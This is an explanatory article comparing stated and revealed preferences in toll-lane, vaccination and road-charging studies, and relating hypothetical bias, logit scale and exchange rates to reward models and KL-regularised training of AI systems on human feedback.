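# Stated and revealed preferences in transport and health economics, and what their differences imply for AI training feedback

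## What are stated and revealed preferences, and what are their counterparts in AI training?

A *stated preference* is one that researchers infer from answers to hypothetical questions or choices, and a *revealed preference* is one that they infer from choices whose consequences the chooser bears. Transport economists use both to estimate the monetary value of an hour saved on the road, and health economists use both to predict who will accept a vaccine, a screening test or a new drug. Stated and revealed preferences often differ. Developers who train AI systems on human feedback can similarly pay people to say which of two answers is better, or look at what users do with the answers they get.

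### A toll lane and a vaccine

In the late 1990s, commuters on a ten-mile stretch of State Route 91 in Orange County, California, could use the free lanes or pay to use express lanes, where the toll changed hourly on a published schedule. Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists’ Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied both the revealed and the stated preferences of these commuters. The revealed-preference data combined 522 people's reports of which lanes they had used with the published toll for the hour and travel times that students measured by repeatedly driving the free lanes on eleven days. The stated-preference data came from 81 people who answered a mailed questionnaire with eight scenarios. Each scenario asked them to choose between two routes that differed only in the toll, the travel time and the chance of a delay.

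The *value of travel time* is the money a traveller would give up to save a unit of travel time. Estimates based on questionnaire answers were considerably lower than those based on drivers' actual choices on the road. Drivers who chose the toll route on the questionnaire didn't have to pay the toll, whereas those who took the express lane on a weekday morning paid it and got to work sooner.

A questionnaire like this is a *choice experiment*, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between described options whose features the researcher varies. Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, ran one with Dutch parents of newborn babies. At the time, the Netherlands gave hepatitis B vaccine only to risk groups but had just decided to offer it to every baby. The researchers wrote to 2,000 families outside the risk groups and showed each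 parent four pairs of imagined situations, which differed in such things as what the parent knew about side effects and whether friends were having their children vaccinated. Parents picked the situation in which they would be more inclined to vaccinate and said how certain they were that they would do it. Four weeks later, those who had agreed to a follow-up got a letter offering the real vaccine, and the researchers checked the national register to see what each family had done. The survey model predicted that 91% of the 247 families they could follow would accept the vaccine, and 84% did.

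### Why economists distrusted surveys and used them anyway

Paul Samuelson set out the idea of revealed preference in 1938 as a way to base the theory of demand on observable purchases instead of unobservable satisfaction. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Daniel McFadden, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on choice, used observed choices to make forecasts. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco, he used residents' existing travel choices to predict that 6.3% of travellers would use it. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share, according to the economist David Henderson, was 6.2%. But McFadden conceded in Access Magazine in 2002 that the forecasts had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. He added that well-structured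 hypothetical choices had since made economists much better at forecasting demand for new products.

Choice experiments developed in transport and marketing, where planners and firms needed to estimate demand for things that were expensive to build and did not exist yet. David Hensher and Jordan Louviere usually get the credit for the first choice models of this kind. Economists were wary from early on. Fiebig and Yoo observe in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences* that the survey data have long worried researchers simply because they are hypothetical. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that respondents' answers leave them no better or worse off, so they may have no real reason to be truthful, consider the price, remember their budget or think hard. Small and colleagues based half their study on a questionnaire but still described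 such data as "tainted by doubt".

Researchers kept using surveys because data on behaviour are also incomplete. They cannot include choices that people have not yet been offered. A 1993 definition, which *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* quotes, limits revealed preference to the "currently available feasible set" of options. That set excludes a planned metro line and any diagnostic test that regulators have not approved or insurers do not cover. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* makes the point about approval and coverage for health care generally.

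The attributes of real options also tend to vary together. On Interstate 15 near San Diego, the site of another toll-lane project of the same period, the operator reset the toll every six minutes to keep the express lanes moving, so the toll was high when the time saving was large. Brownstone and Small (2004), in *Valuing Time and Reliability*, explain that this makes it hard to separate the effects of cost and time. In a questionnaire, the researcher can pair a high toll with a small time saving, a combination that drivers on Interstate 15 would rarely have faced.

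Some features are missing from the records, such as hospital parking or the time patients get face to face with staff. People also sometimes have little choice in what they do. Where governments mandated COVID-19 vaccination, as *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake* notes, vaccination status is weak evidence of what a person wanted.

### Hypothetical bias, and which way it runs

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference in an estimate that arises because the choice had no real consequences. Many researchers specify the direction of the difference in their definitions, though not always the same direction. Brown and Taylor, who studied donations to public goods, defined it in 2000 as overstating true values. Krčál and colleagues, who studied waiting time, used it in 2019 for survey values that are too low. Haghani and colleagues collected about thirty such definitions and proposed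 one that doesn't specify a direction.

Their definition compares the hypothetical setting with a "more realistic" one, which need not be real life. They distinguish five degrees of realism, and route choice shows how these differ:

- an ordinary online survey;
- a laboratory with real stakes, such as a driving simulator in which people sit through the delay and pay the toll;
- a field experiment, in which people drive their own cars on trips that the researcher sets;
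- ordinary trips that drivers report themselves, or that a GPS unit in the car records with their knowledge;
- ordinary trips that researchers trace without affecting them, for instance through mobile-phone network data.

All the studies in the review compared online surveys with a benchmark, and 39 of them used only a laboratory or similar setting as that benchmark. Just seven used the most realistic kind of data. Even seven is a generous count, because four of those studies concern the two toll roads in southern California, where researchers mostly learned which lane drivers had taken by phoning or writing to them. What economists call revealed preference is quite often a person's report of what they did.

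The review covers 57 choice experiments in four fields. The totals below come from its appendices, which record whether the researchers found significant bias in each experiment.

| Field | Studies | Bias found | Mixed | Little or none | Usual direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 | Upward: people say they would pay more than they do |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 | 4 | 3 | Upward |
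| Health | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Too few cases to tell |
| Transport | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Downward: people understate what they would pay to save time |

The problem looks minor in the health studies but nearly universal in the transport studies. The transport results also contradict what most economists expected from the wider literature on surveys, which was that people would exaggerate. Exceptions include an Australian study of how people travel to work, in which the survey value of time was too high for public transport and about right for cars.

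The size of the bias also depends on what the researchers measure. In an experiment on donations to restore land after wildfires, the *opt-in rate*, the share of people who take an option at all, was about three times as high when the donation was hypothetical as when it was real. In another experiment, shoppers overstated how likely they were to buy a steak and how much they would pay for it in total, but not how much extra they would pay for a better cut. That extra is an *exchange rate*, a ratio between the weights people put on two things, here quality and money. Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in many studies across the four fields, with bias in opt-in rates and total willingness to pay but not in exchange rates. Transport is an exception, because the value of travel time is an exchange rate and estimates of it are still biased.

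The fields are not strictly comparable, though. All ten health studies compared people's survey answers with their own earlier or later behaviour, while most transport studies compared different groups of people. One environmental study used both designs and found a smaller bias when the same people did both tasks. A possible reason, suggested in that study, is that people like to act consistently with what they have already said. This may explain some of the good record in health. Haghani and colleagues offer another guess, that patients and doctors take questions about treatment more seriously than shoppers take questions about groceries. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

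### How developers train AI on human feedback

A language model first learns from large amounts of text. To make it useful as an assistant, developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. **Comparisons.** Annotators, usually paid workers, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. These labels are *comparison feedback*.
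2. **Reward model.** The developer trains a second model on the labels until it can predict which answer a person would pick. This *reward model* can then score any answer, including answers that no person has read.
3. **Optimisation.** The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model now stands in for the annotators.

A transport economist would recognise the first two stages. Transport researchers also collect choices, fit a model that explains them using closely related mathematics, and produce numbers that other people act on. The third stage has more direct consequences than most uses of a survey. If annotators favour long answers for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, the reward model will score long answers highly and the language model will learn to give them to everyone who uses it.

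The procedure also assumes that annotators have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many people's labels cancels out the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two assumptions for value-laden questions.

### Which kind of feedback corresponds to what

Economists distinguish revealed from stated preferences by whether the chooser experiences the result of the choice. The same test classifies the main kinds of AI feedback fairly well.

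| Feedback | What the person does | Does the person live with the result? | Nearest counterpart in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | Picks the better of two answers to a prompt, for pay | No | Choice experiment (stated preference) |
| Users' ratings | Clicks thumbs-up, or picks one of two answers to their own question | Partly: the answer matters to them, the click hardly does | In between; closest to a passenger survey after a trip |
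| Behavioural data | Returns, copies, edits or abandons an answer | Yes | Revealed preference |
| Written instructions | Describes in general terms what they want | Only later, if the system follows them | Opinion survey about priorities |

The annotation task in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) has the typical form, although it was meant to evaluate answers, not to train a model. A hundred university students each saw questions from an online platform with two answers side by side, one by an AI system and one by a real user, and said which they would "prefer to like or endorse". None of the students needed the answers, so bad advice had no consequences for them.

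Annotators have one advantage over drivers filling in a questionnaire, since they read the actual answer they are judging, while the drivers read only a description of a commute. But annotators have no use for the answer. A simple choice between two answers also leaves out the option of taking neither, so it can't show whether anyone would have wanted either one. In the economic studies, some of the worst errors in hypothetical answers were about whether people would opt in at all.

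Users who rate answers to their own questions have a use for those answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies services that show a user two answers and record which one the user clicks. Users face no penalty for clicking carelessly, and the usual checks for carelessness are unavailable. A company that employs annotators can plant questions with known answers or give the same item twice, but it cannot do that when users decide what to ask. The paper instead uses a statistical model to estimate how attentive each user was and filters the data accordingly.

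Behavioural data are the closest counterpart in AI training to revealed preferences, such as a driver's choice of lane or a patient's decision to accept a vaccine. The choices have consequences for the person making them. Someone who pastes an answer into a message to a client, for example, will be embarrassed if it is wrong. Behavioural data also share the limitations of revealed preference data. Usage records cover only the answers that existing systems gave, and an employee who has to use the one assistant the company has licensed has little choice, much like a citizen under a vaccine mandate.

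Unlike the other kinds of feedback, a written instruction such as "be concise and accurate" doesn't involve choosing between options, even imaginary ones. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices that the same people made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written prompt did, largely because people struggled to put what they wanted into words.

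AI researchers do not always use "stated" and "revealed" as economists do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then scored answers from 21 language models out of 100. They call the survey priorities "stated" and the scores "revealed". The distinction is real, because the length of an answer, which the survey had not asked about, was more strongly associated with the scores than anything else they measured in the text. But an economist would call both sets of data stated preferences, because the participants were crowdworkers whose scores did not commit them to anything.

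## How is a value calculated from choices?

A commuter who pays $3 to skip a traffic jam shows that the time saved was worth at least $3 to them that morning. To turn many such choices into a figure in dollars per hour, economists need a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the *random utility* model. In this model, each option has a score, called its utility, and people pick the option with the highest score. The score is the sum of the option's features, each multiplied by a weight, plus a random term for influences on the choice that the researcher hasn't measured, such as a child who made the driver late.

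Only the difference between the two scores matters. In simplified form, the model that Brownstone and Small use for the toll roads in southern California is:

express-lane utility − free-lane utility = constant + (cost weight × toll) + (time weight × difference in minutes) + random term

Both weights are negative because people dislike both paying and sitting in traffic. The express lane takes fewer minutes, so the time part counts in its favour. The constant covers any general liking or dislike of toll lanes. If the total is positive, the driver takes the express lane.

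Because researchers can't observe the random term, they can only calculate the probability of each choice. They usually assume that the difference between the two random terms follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then given by the *logit* formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

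Here V is the part of utility that the researcher can measure, and exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. If the options have equal V, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A's V is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Researchers estimate the weights by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

### From weights to dollars per hour

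Utility has no units, so a single weight is hard to interpret, but the ratio of two weights is much more useful. If a trip gets one minute longer, utility falls by the size of the time weight. The toll reduction that would offset this loss equals the time weight divided by the cost weight, and this ratio is called the value of travel time.

Brownstone and Small report the weights for 601 answers to the State Route 91 questionnaire. In the simplest model, the time weight is −0.104 per minute and the cost weight is −0.497 per dollar:

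0.104 ÷ 0.497 = $0.209 per minute, or about $12.55 per hour

The same division puts a price on reliability. The commuters would pay about $5 to avoid one unexpected delay of ten minutes or more.

Two richer models use the same answers. One includes a leaning for or against the toll road for each person, which stays the same across all their answers. The other also lets the weights on time and reliability differ from person to person.

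| | Simplest model | With personal leanings | With personal leanings and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost weight, per dollar | −0.497 | −1.060 | −1.380 |
| Time weight, per minute (average) | −0.104 | −0.218 | −0.277 |
| Constant (average) | −1.502 | −2.452 | −4.870 |
| Value of an hour | $12.55 | $12.35 | $12.08 |
| Value of avoiding one delay | $5.02 | $5.09 | $4.85 |

The cost weight is twice as large for the second group of commuters as for the first, but this doesn't mean that the second group minded tolls twice as much, because both groups are the same people giving the same answers. The time weight rose by about the same proportion, so the value of an hour hardly changed.

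Ratios are not always this stable. David Hensher asked Australians about a high-speed rail service and got substantially higher values of time from more complex models. Brownstone and Small looked for the same effect in their California data and did not find it.

Dividing by an estimated cost weight also makes the uncertainty in the result harder to measure. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the ratio's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is undefined because there is always some chance that the true cost weight is very close to zero. Even when the cost weight is well away from zero, the uncertainty in the ratio is lopsided. The cost weight of −0.497 has a standard error of 0.118. If the true weight were two standard errors closer to zero and the time weight stayed the same, an hour would be worth about $24. If it were two standard errors further from zero, an hour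 would be worth $8.50.

### Why a survey can be right about one thing and wrong about another

The weights in the richer models grew because less of each choice is attributed to the random term. If a researcher doubled every weight and the random term, every predicted choice would stay the same, so choices alone cannot determine the size of either. By convention, researchers fix the size of the random term and measure the weights against it. *Scale* is the factor by which all the weights rise when choices are less random. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that people whose choices depend mostly on factors missing from the model have small weights on all the factors it includes.

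In the simplest toll-road model, a commuter who refuses all tolls on principle adds to the randomness. The second model treats the refusal as a personal leaning, which leaves less randomness to explain. The random term has a fixed standard deviation of about 1.8, and the personal leanings have one of about 3.4. Their combined standard deviation is 3.8, or 2.1 times that of the random term alone. The weights on cost and time also rose by a factor of 2.1 in the second model, which fits this account well.

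The constant affects how many people take the toll road at all. If an express lane saves ten minutes for one dollar, the simplest model's weights on cost and time alone put it ahead by 1.04 − 0.497 = 0.543, and the logit formula gives a 63% chance that a driver takes it. Doubling the scale raises the chance to 75%. Keeping the original scale and adding the constant of −1.502 lowers it to 28%, leaving aside the model's adjustments for things like commuting distance. The value of an hour is $12.55 in all three cases.

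A hypothetical question can therefore distort the exchange rate, the scale or the constant without distorting the others:

- **Scale.** Respondents who answer carelessly make choices more random, which lowers all the weights together. A questionnaire can also raise the scale, because it leaves out many of the distractions of a real commute.
- **Constant.** Respondents who know that nobody will charge them may say yes more readily to anything on offer.
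- **Exchange rate.** Respondents may take an imaginary toll less seriously than an imaginary delay, which makes the value of time too high. If they take the delay less seriously, the value is too low.

This helps explain the result in *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?* (Lusk and Schroeder, 2004), where shoppers overstated how likely they were to buy a steak but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. The most that a shopper would pay for a steak is the constant for buying plus the weights on the steak's qualities, all divided by the size of the cost weight. The extra they would pay for a better cut is the weight on quality divided by the size of the cost weight, because the constant applies to both steaks and cancels out. Exaggerated enthusiasm for buying steak would therefore inflate the first figure but not the second. A review by Haghani and colleagues describes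 an experiment on salmon that had the same result.

The review also found that the result on which studies in different fields agree most is a difference in scale between hypothetical and real choices. In one of the health studies, Mark and Swait compared doctors' survey answers about drugs for alcoholism with the prescriptions they wrote, and found that the weights were equal apart from scale. Anyone who compares weights from a survey with weights from behaviour without allowing for scale may mistake a difference in noise for a difference in what people care about. Small and colleagues avoided this mistake by letting the size of the random term, the constants and the average weights differ between questionnaire answers and real road choices, so the gap they found is in the exchange rate itself.

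Which errors matter depends on the use. Valuing the time that a new road would save mainly requires an accurate exchange rate between time and money, while forecasting how many drivers will pay to use the road also requires an accurate scale and constant.

### The reward model is a logit model

Developers who train AI on comparison feedback usually fit the reward model with the same formula. AI researchers call it the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

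P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward, r, takes the place of utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this a binary logit model, and developers fit it as economists do, by making the observed labels as probable as possible. The main difference is that the toll-road model calculates its score from a short list of weights that anyone can read, while a reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

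The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate reward gaps from the labels. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, A's reward must be 2.2 higher than B's. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is only 0.4. Careless labelling shrinks these gaps. If a third of the labels were coin flips, the 90% would fall to 77% and the gap from 2.2 to 1.2. This is close to a fall in scale, although random labels shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

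Labels of this kind contain no information about the constant. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave the differences between rewards unchanged, and so the predicted labels too. Rawat illustrates this with an engine that a manager can keep or replace. The method recovered rewards that were 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing was right in both cases.

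To recover the constant, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets annotators reject all the answers, an idea borrowed from McFadden's work on choice. Rejection has a reward of zero by definition, so a positive reward means that annotators would accept the answer more often than reject it. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, since people tolerate small errors more readily in a story than in a factual reply.

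The missing constant matters when a system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, which may only be the least bad. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled when the system chose among 32 answers instead of writing one. Their method, which stops writing answers only when one is good enough, cut such failures by 70%. They also point out that an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither answer was valid. Its creators removed those cases before training.

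A reward model contains exchange rates, but they are not listed anywhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model behaves as if it subtracted 0.8 for each factual error and added 0.2 for every extra hundred words. An answer with one more error then scores just as well if it is 400 words longer. If users would accept an extra error only in return for 800 more words of material, the reward model has the wrong exchange rate between accuracy and length, however consistent the annotators were.

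### How the scale of the reward affects training

In a forecast of traffic, the scale affects how decisively the model predicts that people will choose. In AI training, it affects how far the language model moves from where it started. Developers want answers with high rewards, but they also want to keep the abilities that the model already has. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise:

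average reward − β × (average of log(p / p₀))

Here p is the new model's probability of giving a particular answer, and p₀ is the starting model's. Both averages are over the new model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β gives training "more freedom to chase reward" (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

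The best probabilities have an exact formula, and *EXACT* (2026) includes a full derivation. It goes as follows.

1. Raising the probability of one answer slightly changes the total by r − β × (log(p / p₀) + 1) per unit of probability.
2. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising one answer's probability means lowering another's. At the best solution no such swap can help, which means that the expression in step 1 has the same value for every answer.
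3. Rearranging gives log(p / p₀) = r / β + a number that is the same for every answer.
4. Taking exponentials gives p = p₀ × exp(r / β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

The reward appears in this formula only as r / β. Doubling every reward turns exp(r / β) into exp(2r / β), and so does halving β. Doubling the scale of the reward model therefore has the same effect on the best solution as halving the strength of the penalty.

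*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the result in a form that is easier to use for two answers. Training adds (r_A − r_B) / β to the log odds of giving A instead of B. In the invented example, suppose one answer is 600 words longer than another and has one more error. The extra words add 1.2 to its reward and the extra error subtracts 0.8, so its reward is 0.4 higher. If the starting model gave the two equally often and β is 0.2, the trained model gives the longer answer 88% of the time. Doubling the scale of the rewards raises this to 98%.

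With the users' own exchange rate, the length bonus would be 0.1 per hundred words, the long answer would be behind by 0.2, and the trained model would give it only 27% of the time. Doubling the scale would reduce that to 12%. The exchange rate determines which answer training favours and the scale determines how strongly, so a larger scale increases both the benefit of a correct exchange rate and the harm from a wrong one.

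Developers can choose β to offset a scale that is too high or too low overall, but a single β cannot correct for a scale that varies between kinds of prompt. If annotators agree more about computer code than about poems, the reward gaps will be larger for code, and training will change the model's code more than its poetry. That may be sensible if people's tastes in poetry differ, but less so if annotators read poems less carefully. Hess and Train show a similar problem in economics, where a choice model cannot separate differences in scale between people from other reasons why their weights rise and fall together.

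The formula describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many algorithms in use only approximate the objective. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), even adding a constant to all the rewards can change what a model learns from limited data, although it doesn't change the best solution.

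*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly tests the formula. If developers repeat the training, using the latest model as the new starting point each time, the formula multiplies in another factor of exp(r / β) per round, so four rounds should match one round with a quarter of the β. In the experiments, repeated training and a lower β did lead to matching scores from the reward model, but repeated training achieved a significantly higher true reward, which the reward model only estimates.

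## How far did drivers' survey answers differ from their choices on toll roads?

Researchers can check survey answers about the value of time only where people face the same choice between time and money in real life. In the 1990s, evidence from surveys and from actual choices mostly came from different people in different places. As Brownstone and Small recount, Small had suggested in 1992 that an hour of commuting was worth about half the hourly wage before tax. Later survey work by Calfee, Winston and Stempski put the median for long-distance car commuters at only $4 an hour. The low figure might have come from the survey method or from the choice of commuters, since people who don't much mind driving may choose to live far from work. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed both kinds of data from the same road, which the express lanes on State Route 91 (SR 91) and Interstate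 15 (I-15) made possible.

### The lanes and the measurements

SR 91 had four free lanes and two express lanes in each direction. A private operator ran the express lanes at the time and charged cars with three or more people half price. On an eight-mile stretch of I-15, a public project let people driving alone pay to use the carpool lanes, while carpools still travelled free. On both roads, drivers needed a transponder, an electronic tag that pays the toll, and saw the toll on a sign before choosing a lane. Both corridors had little public transport and poor alternative routes, so drivers mainly had to decide which lane to take.

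Drivers could not see how long the free lanes would take, so the researchers assumed that commuters knew from experience what traffic was usually like at each hour. On SR 91, traffic in the express lanes always moved freely, so Small and colleagues assumed that the trip there took a constant eight minutes. They used the students' timed runs to estimate the median time saving at each point in the morning. It averaged 3.3 minutes between 5 and 9 a.m.

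On I-15, Brownstone's team also used loop detectors, sensors in the road surface that register passing vehicles. Turning their readings into speeds requires assumptions about vehicle length, and the detectors often fail. The team found large systematic errors in the data and corrected them statistically.

The changing toll on I-15 also complicated the estimates, because drivers could infer from an unusually high toll that the free lanes were unusually congested that day. If some drivers paid for that reason, drivers as a whole would seem less sensitive to price than they were, and the estimated value of time would be too high. To account for this, the researchers gave the difference between the day's toll and the usual toll at that hour a separate weight in the model.

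The revealed-preference sample on SR 91 combined 438 people from a telephone survey with 84 from a mail survey. Of the 81 people who answered the hypothetical scenarios, 55 also reported real trips. In the mail survey, 87% of people chose the same lanes every day of the week. On I-15, interviewers telephoned a panel of travellers five times, and the results below come from the calls in autumn 1998 and autumn 1999.

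### Stated values were about half of revealed values

Brownstone and Small report that drivers on SR 91 had a median value of time of $20 an hour based on their real choices and $9 an hour based on their survey answers. These figures come from an early version of the study by Small and colleagues, whose final estimates are somewhat closer together. The I-15 comparison comes from a doctoral dissertation by Arindam Ghosh, who studied people who already had a transponder. His data included 266 real choices and 306 hypothetical ones, mostly from the same people in the same telephone interview.

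| Median value of an hour | Revealed | Stated | Stated as a share of revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 91, as reported by Brownstone and Small | $20 | $9 | 45% |
| SR 91, final estimates by Small and colleagues | $21.46 | $11.92 | 56% |
| The same, allowing for a different taste for the toll lanes at 7–8 a.m. | $27.44 | $11.99 | 44% |
| The same, also modelling the decisions to carpool and to get a transponder | $23.64 | $10.88 | 46% |
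| I-15, transponder holders | $40 | $16 | 40% |

The 90% intervals in the final SR 91 estimates are wide, from about $11 to $29 for the revealed median and from $7 to $21 for the stated one. But the stated median was lower in every version of the model, and Brownstone and Small describe the difference as statistically significant on both roads.

In the final model, the SR 91 gap arises because the weight on time was much smaller in drivers' answers than in their behaviour, while the weight on cost differed less. For a household with an income below $60,000 and a commute of median length, the weights from behaviour are about −1.87 per dollar and −0.69 per minute, which imply a value of time of about $22 an hour. The weights from answers are about −1.00 per dollar and −0.20 per minute, which imply about $12 an hour. The weight on time is therefore about 70% smaller in the answers, and the weight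 on cost about 45% smaller. Small and colleagues could not rule out that the two cost weights were really the same, in which case the whole gap would come from the weight on time. One possible reason for the gap is that drivers overestimate how much time the express lanes save them.

For the average trip, a saving of 3.3 minutes is worth $1.18 at the median value revealed by drivers' choices and about 66 cents at the median value stated in surveys. The difference of about 52 cents is small for a single trip, but a planner who adds up the savings for every car on a congested road over decades will get very different totals depending on which value they use.

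These studies don't show whether drivers also understate the value of reliability in surveys, because the survey and real-choice results have different units. Small and colleagues doubted that survey respondents would understand percentiles of travel time, so they asked about the chance of a ten-minute delay. The real-choice model measures unreliability in minutes.

The $40 figure for I-15 may overstate how much commuters in general value their time, because people who choose to get a transponder probably value theirs more than others do. When Ghosh modelled a wider group of commuters, including their decisions about carpooling and getting a transponder, the revealed median was between $21 and $27, depending on the model and how he calculated the median. Commuters without a transponder had a stated median of $13. The stated values of $13 and $16 are about half to three-fifths of even the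 wider group's $27. In another of his models, which used both stated and revealed data on 456 commuters, the revealed median was three times the stated one.

### Bringing the two roads together

Revealed values of time generally looked higher on I-15 than on SR 91. In one analysis of the 1999 interviews, Steimetz and Brownstone estimated a median of $45 an hour. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimated weights, which Brownstone and Small consider the better method, lowered the median to $30. That was still 50% higher than on SR 91, which raised the question of whether the results depended on the particular road or questionnaire.

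Brownstone and Small tested this by reweighting the I-15 sample to match the mix of incomes and commuting distances on SR 91. If, for example, long-distance commuters on modest incomes made up 20% of the SR 91 sample but only 10% of the I-15 sample, each such commuter in the I-15 sample would count double. With the same model and the new weights, the median on I-15 fell to $22, close to the $20 on SR 91, so most of the difference between the roads apparently came from differences between their drivers.

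The authors found this agreement surprising, since the two projects set tolls differently and the researchers used different questionnaires and methods. But the agreement is less precise than it looks, because the 90% confidence band around the $22 runs from $9, the stated value on SR 91, to $40, twice the revealed value. Reweighting can't explain the gap between answers and behaviour on I-15, because mostly the same people supplied both.

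### The case for trusting behaviour

Brownstone and Small say they cannot be certain which kind of data is more trustworthy, but they give two arguments for preferring data on drivers' actual choices. First, other researchers had found that stated values of time depend strongly on the survey's design, such as the range of tolls and times it offers. Second, planners work with actual travel times, so if people respond differently to a real ten-minute delay than to an imaginary one, the response to the real delay is what matters for deciding whether to build a road.

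The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because revealed values also depend on the researcher's decisions. The revealed medians in their own comparison range from $20 to $45, and a change in the method of averaging accounts for $15 of the difference on I-15. The second argument is stronger, but only for showing what drivers do when they save real minutes. A driver who pays the toll because she left home late, or because she thinks the free lanes are slower than they are, still adds to the revealed value. This does not establish that her choice on the road is a better guide to her interests than her survey answer.

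### Charging drivers in Copenhagen and Sydney

Toll lanes are rare, so other researchers have set up their own road charges. In the AKTA experiment in Copenhagen, a team fitted GPS units to the cars of about 500 people, recorded how each person normally drove, and calculated what that driving would cost under hypothetical road charges. They then switched on the charges for eight weeks or more and showed drivers the cost of every trip. Some schemes charged by the kilometre, with the highest rates in the inner city, and another charged for crossing from one zone into the next. Participants kept whatever they saved compared with their normal driving. Nielsen's 2002 conference paper on the experiment gives the expected maximum as 5,000 kroner (about €600) per scheme. Two hundred participants had answered a stated preference survey beforehand.

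Under road pricing, drivers' daily distance fell by between 0 and 40%, depending on the place and the scheme (Rich, Axhausen and colleagues, 2007, *Road pricing and its consequences for individual travel patterns*). *The AKTA Road Pricing Experiment in Copenhagen* (Nielsen and Sørensen, 2008) reports that the changes were larger than the researchers had expected from earlier surveys and models. The money at stake seems to have mattered more than habit, which they had thought would limit the response.

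This result alone is weak evidence about the value of time. Drivers who change their behaviour a lot in response to a charge may care more about money than they said, which would make an hour worth fewer dollars to them. Haghani and colleagues nevertheless list Copenhagen among the studies in which surveys gave values of time that were too low. It is safest to treat the Copenhagen study as having two findings, one about how much people respond to charges and the other about how they trade money for time.

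For *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014) tracked 148 Sydney motorists by GPS for ten weeks. They measured each person's normal driving for the first five weeks, then charged them for driving in the other five. The basic rate was 15 cents a kilometre, or 20 cents for drivers aged 30 or under, and the charge also depended on speeding and driving at night. Each driver started with enough money to cover the charges for their normal driving. Someone who paid 15 cents a kilometre and normally drove 1,000 kilometres would start with $150. If they drove only 600 kilometres, they would pay $90 and keep $60.

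The same people answered a choice experiment about whether they would keep their current trips or accept a change in return for a lower charge. Half did so before the driving study and half afterwards. Fifer, Rose and Greaves counted how many individuals behaved inconsistently with their answers, rather than comparing average values as is usual. They used several definitions of bias. One definition counted drivers as biased if the survey model gave less than a 50% probability to the changes they actually made. Between one in five and one in two drivers showed bias, depending on the definition.

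These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. Choices are partly random, so even an unbiased survey would mispredict some people. The shares also combine drivers who changed on the road but not in the survey with drivers who did the reverse. The study is good evidence that a person's survey answers don't reliably predict their behaviour, but it doesn't estimate the size of any error in the value of time.

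Both experiments also differ from a real toll because participants could gain money but not lose it. A driver who ignored the charges ended up no poorer than before, whereas a commuter on SR 91 had to pay with her own money.

### Australian commuters and the opposite error

Stated values of time are sometimes too high rather than too low. *An empirical investigation of values of travel time savings* (2020), the Australian exception in the review by Haghani and colleagues, found this for public transport but not for cars. Its revealed data came from a household travel survey in which people in Sydney reported their own trips.

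In that study, the gap was much smaller when the survey built its options around a trip that was really available and showed the full range of possible travel times instead of a single figure. This supports Brownstone and Small's complaint that survey values depend on the survey. But such a design may not always help. In a laboratory experiment by Hultkrantz and Savsin, referring people to a real experience lowered the stated value of time. That would have been an improvement if the value had been too high, but it was already too low.

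### Fourteen studies, about ten sets of data

Eleven of the 14 transport studies in the review by Haghani and colleagues found significant bias, but several of the studies share data. The evidence for bias is weaker when the studies are grouped by data source.

| Source of the data | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SR 91 and I-15, California | 4 | Stated value of time lower |
| Copenhagen charging experiment | 1 | Stated value of time lower |
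| Laboratory experiments in which students bought and sold time | 2 | Stated value of time lower |
| Sydney charging experiment | 2 | Bias in many individuals; no estimate for the value of time |
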